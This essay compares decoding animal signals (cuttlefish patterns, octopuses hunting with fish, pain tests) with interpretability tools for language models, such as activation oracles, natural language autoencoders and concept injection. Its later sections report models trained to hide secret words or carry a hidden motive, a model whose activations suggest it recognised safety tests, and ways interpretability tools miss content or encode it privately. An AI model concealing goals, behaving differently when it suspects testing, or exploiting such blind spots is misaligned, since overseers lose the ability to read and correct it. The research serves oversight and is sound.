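Some biologists have tried to read meanings from the patterns alone. In 1982 Martin Moynihan and Arcadio Rodaniche proposed that the patterns of Caribbean reef squid form a visual language with a kind of grammar. Later researchers have not confirmed this, and a catalogue of patterns can't confirm it unless it also records how other squid respond. More recently, Benjamin Burford and Bruce Robison filmed Humboldt squid in the deep sea, where the squid's own light makes their skin patterns visible. They suggested that the order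 of the patterns might matter. Bard mentions in *Squid's Glowing Skin Patterns May Be Code* that Burford hoped to play such patterns back to squid, the experiment that could show whether the order matters.

Much of the activity in a cephalopod's skin may not be communication at all. Camouflage is useful enough to explain why the colour-changing system evolved, so the system's complexity doesn't imply that cephalopods have complicated things to communicate. Some of the most striking patterns seem to be aimed at prey. Hunting broadclub cuttlefish send dark stripes down their heads and arms, and *Stealth and deception* (2025) found that crabs were less likely to react to an approaching shape when it carried such stripes. The stripes' steady downward movement probably masks the looming movement of a predator, though a person watching might mistake the display for a signal.

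Other patterns may not be directed at anyone. *Investigating body patterning in aquarium-raised flamboyant cuttlefish (Metasepia pfefferi)* found travelling waves in 8 of the species' 11 body patterns, during all sorts of activities, which makes it doubtful that the waves carry a particular message. Octopuses also change their patterns while they sleep, and in 2023 Reiter's group reported that these patterns resemble waking ones. Godfrey-Smith suggests that some of a cuttlefish's constant colour changes may accidentally express what is going on inside it. In that case they would be cues, and an interpreter might still learn the animal's state from them, even if other cuttlefish don't.

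Godfrey-Smith's contrast also partly reflects how little anyone has tested cephalopods. Biologists have played sounds to monkeys and birds for decades, while Cohen-Bodénès and Neri described their vibration playback as the first in cephalopod research. Some patterns that seem to go unread may turn out to have readers. But most cephalopods live alone and would have had fewer chances than baboons to evolve fine discrimination of one another's signals, so it seems reasonable to expect fewer such readers among them.

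### Hunting with fish

Day octopuses hunt alongside several species of reef fish without any human training. An octopus catches hidden prey by spreading the web between its arms over a rock or coral and feeling underneath. Fish can't reach into such places, but they search the reef faster. Sampaio and colleagues spent about 120 hours diving, mostly to film these groups in the Red Sea, and reconstructed the movements of every animal in 13 hunts.

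The researchers looked at the animals in pairs. If one moved off and the other followed, they counted a "pull". If the first came back because the other had stayed put, they counted an "anchor". Goatfish, especially the blue form of the goldsaddle goatfish, did most of the pulling. Octopuses did most of the anchoring and had the most influence when the researchers combined pulls and anchors. The goatfish largely determined where the group might go, while the octopus determined whether and when it went.

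The octopus hunted differently depending on its company:

| Octopus hunting | Web spread, times per 100 seconds | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 4.6 seconds |
| With blacktip groupers | 4.7 | 7.4 seconds |
| With blue goatfish | 2.4 | 13.8 seconds |

Multiplying the two columns shows that the octopus had its web spread for about a third of the time in every case. With goatfish it made fewer attempts and stayed longer at each one. In a separate experiment, the researchers placed empty and baited structures near octopuses. When fish had already attacked a structure, the octopuses spread their webs over it about 95% of the time, and they stayed longer if it contained food. The longer attempts with goatfish therefore probably mean that the hunting was more successful. Octopuses also sometimes punched fish, mostly blacktip groupers, which tend to wait for others to find the food.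 They punched less when blue goatfish were present.

An octopus and a goatfish come close to Davidson's triangulation, but very little of their coordination requires signals. A goatfish that darts at a crevice is trying to catch something, and the octopus can use the movement as a cue. An octopus's punch is what Smit calls coercion, because it works by moving the fish away. Their shared interest in the prey may be enough to coordinate the rest.

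Fish seem to signal during some hunts. In 2013 Alexander Vail and colleagues described coral trout that did headstands over crevices where prey was hiding, which attracted partners such as octopuses. *Dynamic color change in the grouper Variola louti* reports that lyretail groupers show a white stripe on the head to other hunters, including day octopuses, and suggests that the stripe is a threat. Researchers could test this by checking whether an octopus gives way more often when the stripe is showing. Octopuses and fish work together despite their separately evolved brains, probably because each can see what the other is doing and both benefit.

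### Asking an octopus a question

An interpreter can also find out whether an animal liked an experience without using signals, by giving it a choice. In a conditioned place preference test, an animal has the experience in one of two different-looking places and later chooses where to spend its time. If it spends more time than before in the place where it had the experience, it probably liked it, and if it spends less, it probably disliked it. *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* describes how researchers have long used this test on rodents, at first mainly to study drugs.

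Robyn Crook used it in 2021 to ask whether an injury feels bad to an octopus. Many animals pull away from harm by reflex, which shows only that their nerves detect it. Crook's experiment went as follows:

1. Each octopus explored a box whose chambers had different patterns on the walls, and she noted which chamber it preferred.
2. She injected dilute acetic acid into one arm and shut the octopus in the chamber it had preferred. Other octopuses got an injection of salt water instead.
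3. Later she let the octopuses choose again. Those that had received acid now avoided the chamber, while those that had received salt water did not.
4. In another test, octopuses that had received acid were given a local anaesthetic and kept in a chamber they had not preferred. They later came to prefer it.
5. The anaesthetic had no such effect on octopuses that had not received acid.

The salt water injections show that handling and the needle don't explain the avoidance. The last step shows that octopuses don't simply enjoy the anaesthetic, so they probably valued the relief. The octopuses also groomed the injected spot and removed skin from it with their beaks, and the anaesthetic stopped this. Recordings from the nerves between arm and brain showed a long burst of activity after the acid injection, and the anaesthetic silenced it.

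Crook concluded that octopuses probably feel pain. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* explains that nobody can prove that any animal feels pain, but that several kinds of evidence can together make a good case, including protective behaviour, changed preferences and a willingness to give something up for relief. Most people accept similar evidence for rats, although a sceptic could object in both cases that an animal might learn to avoid a place without feeling anything.

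The test suits cephalopods because it avoids most of the difficulties of interpreting their signals. The experimenter judges the answer by where the whole animal goes, so the movements of a single arm don't matter. They don't need to know what any skin pattern means or spend years teaching the animal a code. They also set up the two answers in advance, whereas Quine's linguist had to work out which words meant yes and no before asking anything. However, the octopus can only compare the options it is offered, and asking it about pain requires hurting it.

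Gentler versions could help to interpret displays. An experimenter could show an octopus films of a dark octopus in one chamber and of a pale one in another, with the same posture and movements in both. If the octopus later avoided the chamber where it had seen the dark one, this would be evidence that the dark colour itself is a threat, even if the octopus had not visibly reacted to the films.

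## Translating the internal states of artificial networks into words

Crook could record from the nerves that join an octopus's arm to its brain, but not from its whole nervous system. With an artificial network, an interpreter can record every activation for any input. The interpreter can also change just one activation and rerun the input to see what difference it makes. Running the same input repeatedly doesn't change a network whose weights stay fixed, whereas an animal may respond differently to a call it has heard before.

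Researchers can make a complete record of an artificial network's internal states, which Quine's linguist could not do for the speaker he was translating. But the record is only a list of numbers, and somebody still has to work out how those numbers relate to things like rabbits or the weather.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple program that learns to detect one property in a network's activations. Suppose an interpreter records activations for 1,000 French sentences and 1,000 English ones. The probe learns a weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted total is positive for French and negative for English. If it also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about the language. The network may not use that information, just as a program can sort fruit bats' calls by differences that bats ignore. A probe also can't detect properties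 it wasn't trained to detect.

A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of patterns, called features, without researchers specifying what to look for. It rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of these features. For example, the activation at the end of a line about a carrot might be rebuilt as 0.9 of feature 12 plus 0.4 of feature 4,071, with every other feature at zero.

The interpreter still doesn't know what feature 12 is. A person, or another language model, has to read the passages that activate it most strongly and think of a name. If the passages all mention carrots, the feature might stand for carrots, for vegetables or for things that rabbits eat. This resembles Quine's "gavagai" problem, although an interpreter can write new test sentences far faster than Quine's linguist could find new cases. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) points out that probes test for predefined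 properties and sparse autoencoders find features, but neither directly produces a readable explanation.

### Activation oracles

Activation verbalization means training a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer any question about an activation, building on a method that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2024.

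Nobody can type an activation into a prompt, so the researchers insert it while the oracle is running:

1. They run the model under study, called the target, on some text and record its activations at one layer.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer's number, a row of question marks as placeholders (one for each activation) and a question, such as whether the text is positive.
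3. When the oracle has processed the prompt through its second layer, they add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.

If h is the oracle's own activation, v is the recorded one and |h| means the length of h, the new activation is:

h + |h| × v/|v|

For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), so the new activation is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The recorded activation v contributes only its direction, scaled to the length of h so that the oracle can process it. Karvonen and colleagues added this vector to h because replacing h made the activations grow too large during training.

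The oracle starts as a copy of the target and trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the target has received, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones. Researchers can make any number of these prediction examples from ordinary text.

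In training, the answer is usually in the text or easy to infer from it. An oracle might therefore learn only to recover the text from the activations and then answer as any reader would. To test for this, the researchers needed questions whose answers were not in the text.

The researchers tested the oracle on 20 versions of a model, each trained to give clues to a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle received activations from prompts that didn't contain the secret word and had to name it. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for reading activations. The researchers also tested two other kinds of secret. On one of the three kinds, the oracle did worse than having the model complete a phrase like "The secret is", a method that doesn't use activations.

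In another test, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then recorded the models' activations as they processed only a person's name. Asked for the person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore seem to recover some information that isn't in the text, though their scores are low. The target models' own knowledge was also patchy. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

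An oracle that starts as a copy of its target has an advantage that no interpreter of animals has. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested whether this advantage is necessary by using one model to read activations from models of other families and sizes, with a converter trained for each. The results were largely comparable to those of models reading themselves, so the reader and the target need not share a design. But the converters learned from activations paired with the texts that produced them, which is more like learning from a bilingual dictionary than matching two systems by structure alone. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which models explained their own computations better than a different model could.

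### Natural Language Autoencoders

To train an oracle, people need questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that avoids this. It works in four steps:

1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record one activation and scale it to a length of 1.
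2. A verbalizer, which is a modified copy of the target, receives only this activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A reconstructor, which is a copy of the target cut off at the layer where the activation came from, receives only the description and computes an activation from it.
4. A program measures how far the reconstructed activation is from the original.

If h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction, the error is |h − R(z)|², the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the average error and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors, so it doesn't require anyone to know what the activation means.

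The verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word, and at first it wrote nonsense. Before this training, the researchers therefore gave texts to another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked it to describe what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the descriptions.

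The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose there are only four activations, each with two numbers. Their mean is (3, 3).

| Original | Squared distance from the mean | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| (1, 5) | 8 | (2, 4) | 2 |
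| (5, 1) | 8 | (4, 2) | 2 |
| (5, 5) | 8 | (4, 4) | 2 |

The score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A reconstructor that got the first number exactly right but always gave 3 for the second would score 0.5. That score measures how much was lost, but it doesn't show that the loss was everything the second number distinguished.

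After the preparation, the scores were typically 0.3–0.4, and further training raised them to 0.6–0.8. The descriptions also improved, though sometimes only slightly, on five tests where the researchers had good reason to expect certain information in the activations. One score for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 83% to 86%. Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction score of the three models but the best results on four of the five tests. Differences between the models make this hard to interpret, but a better reconstruction clearly doesn't guarantee a more informative description.

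### Checking a description by acting on it

Researchers can test a description of a network's internal state by altering the network's activations, which is rarely possible with an animal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The descriptions of its activation at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second, already mentioned a rabbit.

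The researchers then edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line. The model now tended to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time and some of the endings were garbled.

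Adding anything related to mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, even if the original description was wrong about a plan to rhyme. Another experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't include any particular number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but the effect depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

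Descriptions can also lead to predictions about something outside the network. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The same happened with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish in four other conversations, and in each case the descriptions hardly ever mentioned a wrong language.

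The model seemed to be looking for signs of the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that its training data included questions that had been translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language, and they later found such data. Nobody had used the training data to choose the descriptions, so this discovery is much stronger evidence than a plausible description alone. But one correct guess doesn't show how often such guesses are right.

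It is harder to check a claim about how a model interprets its situation. During safety tests, some descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned that the situation seemed to be a test, although the model hadn't written this. The researchers couldn't check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect that belief. They compared tests with real conversations, rewrote the tests to be more realistic, and altered activations in a direction associated with being tested. The descriptions mostly changed as the researchers expected. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness of being tested in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

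These percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure how often the model believed it was being tested. In one test, the model sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, and the descriptions mentioned this less often than the text did. Even descriptions of activations right next to such a statement could omit it.

### What a round trip can miss

Somebody who can't read Finnish might check a translation into Finnish by asking a second translator to put it back into English. If the text comes back with a different meaning, something has gone wrong. If it comes back intact, the translation is probably good, but both translators may have learned from the same faulty dictionary. If that dictionary swaps the Finnish words for "five" and "six", an invitation for five o'clock will come back unchanged, even though the Finnish guest will read it as six o'clock.

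The verbalizer and reconstructor are in a worse position than these translators because they train together and are rewarded only for accurate reconstruction. They could develop a private code in which the order of the paragraphs, or an odd choice of word, stands for something no human reader would guess. In early experiments without the preparatory summaries, some pairs produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising. Juba and Sudan's Alice and Bob had the same problem, since succeeding at their task didn't prove that they meant the same thing by "left" and "right".

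Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the exact wording of the verbalizer's descriptions probably didn't contain much hidden information. This test wouldn't detect a code in which an ordinary word had consistently taken on a new meaning, because a good paraphrase would preserve it. The successful edits to the descriptions are some evidence against such a code.

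A description could also pass the test by quoting the text the target had read. The reconstructor has the same early layers as the target, so it could run the quotation through them and produce nearly the same activation. The interpreter would learn what the target had read, but not how the target had interpreted it. The researchers saw some quotation. The limit on the description's length prevents the verbalizer from copying a long text in full, but the verbalizer can still copy the most useful parts.

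The verbalizer's own knowledge is another possible source of error. In one experiment, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictional Oxford study and had a hidden motive connected with it. Descriptions of its activations sometimes named the study, although the texts used to train the verbalizer on activations never mentioned it. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so it had already learned about the study, and the name could have come from either the activation or the verbalizer's own weights. The descriptions were useful in both cases. Anthropic reports that an automated investigator uncovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time with them and less than 3% of the time without them. But to learn what an activation contains, an interpreter needs to separate the two sources, perhaps by using a verbalizer that had never learned about the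 study.

### False claims

Confabulation here means a fluent description that contains claims with no basis in what it describes, and it is common in the output of these verbalizers. One description of an activation from the carrot couplet contained the unfounded claim that the text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, included the name of a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

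Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another language model check such claims against the original text. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false ones were usually related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and don't trust individual details.

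The reconstructor is of only limited help in identifying false claims in a description. On average, deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too inconsistent to show which claims were false. An error such as naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may worsen the reconstruction very little, since the description is still nearly right.

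All these checks concern claims about the text, which a person can read. A person can't use the text to check a claim that the model was planning a rhyme or expecting a reward. Such claims might be confabulated more or less often than claims about the text, and only experiments like the edits can test them.

### Blind spots

An oracle can also fail to report something that is present. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of a model to give clues to a hidden word, using the words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". They then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each version. It would be natural to expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf", but it was worse. These are the results for models that had trained only on the game and gave helpful clues:

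| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Oracle named the exact word | Oracle named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with no hidden word | 94% | 99% |
| One hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| One hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The information had reached the oracle, since a probe could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations. Undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers also made the word more likely to appear in its answers. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", while the "moon" oracle did the opposite.

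The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because it was always in the background during training and never helped answer a question. Vervets habituate to repeated calls in a similar way. The experiments covered only five words and one model design, and the effect was much weaker for models that had learned to refuse to discuss the word. But an interpreter could easily run into the same problem, because training an oracle on the model they suspect is an obvious step, and it could make the oracle miss whatever is always present in that model.

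### How sure an oracle is

Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles give an answer even when they have little basis for one. An interpreter could tolerate this if an oracle's confidence indicated its accuracy. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested several measures of confidence on four oracles, with 20 secret words and 6,000 questions for each oracle. The last column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance.

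| Source of the confidence | Answers correct | Right answer gets the higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 40–53% |
| Agreement among 20 answers to the same question | 22–43% | 72–89% |
| The oracle's probabilities for a list of 20 possible words | 53–65% | 92–96% |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether their answers were right. One wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 22% of the time, and another gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong than when it was right. Instruction-following models tend to express high confidence whatever the question, and the oracles had apparently kept this tendency.

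Giving the oracles a list of words also increased accuracy. When they answered freely, most of their wrong answers were words outside the list, such as "secret" and "password", often taken from the question. On those questions, the oracles picked the right word from the list between a third and a half of the time, so their activations contained more information than their free answers did.

The best method therefore works only if the interpreter already has a list that includes the right answer. Somebody investigating an unfamiliar mind usually doesn't have one. Repeating the question doesn't require a list, but an oracle with a blind spot could give the same wrong answer 20 times. Free answers can also be too vague to check. Torrielli and colleagues cite a study by Arya Jakkli and colleagues that found this problem in about half of the answers in tests related to AI safety.

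### Separating the reading from the answer

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false claims by splitting the task between two models. The first receives an activation and tries to write out the text that produced it, without seeing any question. The second then answers questions using only this reconstructed text. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the mistake was already in the reconstructed text.

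To improve the reconstructions, the researchers sampled eight for each training text and trained the model to prefer the better ones. They judged a reconstruction by whether another model could use it to answer questions about the original correctly, and by whether it contained the right names and numbers. They then tested the method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, a kind of text the model hadn't been trained on.

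| Method | Invented a name | Correct name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier methods, including activation oracles | 87–99% | 1–9% | 32–39% | 99–100% |
| New method before preference training | 6% | 0% | 49% | 96% |
| New method after preference training | 10% | 3% | 27% | 70% |
| Answering with no information | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The new method produced far fewer invented names, mainly because it left names out. After preference training, it identified the patient's sex no better than uninformed guessing would, while the earlier methods almost always got it right. It did better on general meaning, such as the intention behind a harmful request. This is still progress, because it is usually better for an interpreter to omit a name than to invent one.

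Zhao and colleagues didn't compare their method with Natural Language Autoencoders, although they repeat Hiskias Dingeto's criticism that a good reconstruction may capture only the gist or depend on a private code. Their own method is limited in a different way because it aims to recover what the model read, while the most interesting thing about an activation may be what the model has added, such as a plan to rhyme with "grab it".

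### What a network is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which asks which of a network's internal states it can put into words. Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, explain how it works:

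1. Researchers calculate how a tiny change in an activation h would change the network's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones.
2. They average this over many texts to get a table of numbers, J.
3. To read a new activation, they multiply it by J, which estimates its typical effect on the final layer.
4. They pass the result through the network's own last step, which turns it into a ranking of all the words in its vocabulary.

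Gurnee and colleagues interpret the top-ranked words as those the network is "poised to verbalize", though it may never write them. Unlike a probe, the ranking gives some evidence about how the network uses an activation, because it depends on the activation's effects.

The researchers call the set of such representations the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, which in one theory of the human brain is the small part of its activity that becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe an image that comes to mind but not the circuits adjusting their posture. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026), the study found a similar division in language models, where most processing remains automatic and inaccessible. Dehaene and Naccache (2026),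 in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, locate the reportable part in a band of intermediate layers. Both helped develop the theory, and Anthropic invited their comments, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An interpreter who only wants to know what the network can report does not need to settle whether the comparison holds for consciousness.

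According to a summary by the company Apolo, the J-space accounts for only a few percent of the variance in the activations. Natural Language Autoencoders can reconstruct 60% to 80% of the variance from words. The two figures come from different methods and can't be compared directly, but they may well be compatible. The reconstructor is itself most of a language model, so given a description of a text, it can work out much of the routine processing that such a text would cause, although the description never mentions that processing. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't mean that the words express most of what is in the activation. Variance also doesn't measure importance, since a small part of the activation could determine most of what the model writes.

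People may still be able to describe the rest of the network's state in words. "Verbalizable" here refers to what the network itself tends to put into words, and people can often describe things that a system can't report, as biologists do with bat sonar. Much of a language model's processing, such as tracking whether a bracket is still open, may be similar.

Some concepts are also missing from the J-lens's list because they take more than one word. Gong and colleagues gave a model a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To reach the answer, "event horizon", the model presumably has to represent a black hole, but the J-lens could show only "black", in eighth place. The researchers used such words as clues to generate longer phrases, then scored each phrase by how well its activation matched the original, and "black hole" scored highest. Across 2,400 sentences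 and five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten about 37% of the time. Most failures occurred because the method never proposed the right phrase, so a better search should find more.

None of these methods can directly reveal alien content. The J-lens can return only words from the vocabulary, and a verbalizer trained on human text will describe any activation in familiar terms, whether or not they fit. A better sign would be an activation that no description captures, but that reliably changes what the network does when researchers alter it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a possible case: a model may be unable to put into words a hidden trigger for one of its behaviours, even though other techniques can detect the trigger. Such a trigger could still be something people would easily understand, such as an unusual phrase. Before calling any such category alien, researchers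 would have to check whether people could learn it from examples.

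## Talking with language models and making new words for machine concepts

A language model writes in English, so an interpreter can ask it questions instead of decoding its activations. But the model learned its words from text, without taking part in most of the activities in which people use them, and philosophers disagree about whether its sentences mean anything. Researchers have begun to test whether a model's descriptions of its own states depend on those states.

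### Whether a model's sentences mean anything

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) starts from an ambiguous sentence, "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita says this because she thinks she sees a flying mammal, but the object is a baseball bat. Everyone else can see that it's a baseball bat and would naturally assume she meant that. What she said still seems false, apparently because she meant the animal. The paper extends the point to pronouns, to words like "tall", and finally to all words, since any string of sounds could belong to many possible languages.

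The intention need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and what she intends depends on which concept led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing equivalent to these concepts. The program gives "bat" the same numbers in every sentence, training teaches the network only to predict tokens, and a network of the same type could process protein sequences instead. They compare a model's output to an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence. In their view, the output has no meaning of its own, though people read meaning into it and often learn something by doing so.

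The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks. The word always starts with the same embedding, but each layer then computes an activation that also reflects the surrounding words. In 2019 Emily Reif and colleagues examined the activations for "die" in the language model BERT and found separate groups for the verb, the playing piece and the German article. A model can therefore be in different states when it writes about the two kinds of bat, and this difference can affect what it writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the network's numbers still allow many interpretations, but a sceptic could say the same of the neurons in Sita's brain.

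Other philosophers think that a word's history can give it a meaning. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, who learns the name "Peano" from an unreliable web page claiming that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano (Gödel proved it), although she knows nothing else about him. Her word refers to Peano because she got it from people who used it for him, and Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can get names from its training text in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that, according to Saul Kripke, a person who borrows a name must intend to use it as its previous users did. For example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

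Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose written language looks exactly like English but means something quite different. A model trained on that community's texts would have the same weights and give the same answers as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. The argument poses little problem for Mandelkern and Linzen, because if history helps determine what words mean, two identical models can mean different things by the same sentence.

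Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill look instead at how a model's internal states relate to each other. On this approach, a system means "and" by a word if it infers "A and B" from A together with B, and each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic AND-gate has the same pattern, though it may only be switching a light. Their objection works well against such a small pattern, but a larger one allows fewer interpretations, just as adding a fifth village showed which of two matchings was right, although it may never allow only one. Anders Søgaard combines the two approaches in a 2025 paper, concluding that models' words have meaning through their relations to other words and through what they refer to, and that both internal structure and outside causes contribute.

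In "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein distinguish whether a model represents things from whether it wants or intends anything. They conclude that models do represent things, partly because of a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Li's team could read the positions of the pieces from the network's activations. When they edited the activations to change a piece, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for wants and intentions inconclusive. If they are right that models represent things, any argument that models' outputs are meaningless has to rest on a lack of intentions.

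In "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022), Murray Shanahan warned against taking words like "knows" and "believes" literally when they are applied to models. When somebody asks a model which country is south of Rwanda and it answers "Burundi", he thinks the person has really asked which words are likely to come next in human text. He and his colleagues later discussed the game of twenty questions, in which a human player starts by choosing an object. A model may say it has thought of an object when it hasn't chosen one. If the player gives up and regenerates the model's final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies.

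"I have thought of an object" is ordinary English, and the player knows what would make it true, but the model may not be in any such state. Anyone can check an answer about Burundi on a map, but checking an answer about the model's own state requires a different method.

### Whether self-reports depend on internal states

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. It had probably learned this explanation from human writing about addition.

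To find reports that do depend on a model's state, an experimenter can put a known state there first. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a method called concept injection:

1. He recorded a model's activation for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. The result is a pattern that stands for bread.
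2. He told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.
3. On some trials he added the bread pattern to the activations at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.
4. A second model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept, and if the claim came before any mention of the concept.

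For example, if the activation for bread is (3, 5) and the average is (2, 1), the pattern is (1, 4). At strength 2, Lindsey would add (2, 8) to each activation.

The order of the answer matters because a model with a bread pattern in its activations tends to write about bread, and it could then infer from its own text that something was wrong. In one trial with "amphitheaters", the model first denied any injected thought, then mentioned amphitheaters in passing and changed its answer.

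Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, but they did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions where the right answer was no.

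In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's previous answer and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. If he had also injected the bread pattern into the activations before that answer, the model was more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no such effect, so the claim depended on an earlier internal state.

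Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Leaving out incoherent answers, they got these results, which varied with the layer:

| Model | Claimed to detect a thought | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4–54% | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32% | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |

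When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about three-quarters of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. When a model does name the right concept, it is probably because the injected pattern made the word for that concept more likely.

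Some of the yes answers are also doubtful. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often when asked whether another model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it answered yes in 29% of coherent trials when asked if it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the question about itself at that setting, so it does seem to detect injected thoughts to some extent, in addition to having a general tendency to answer yes.

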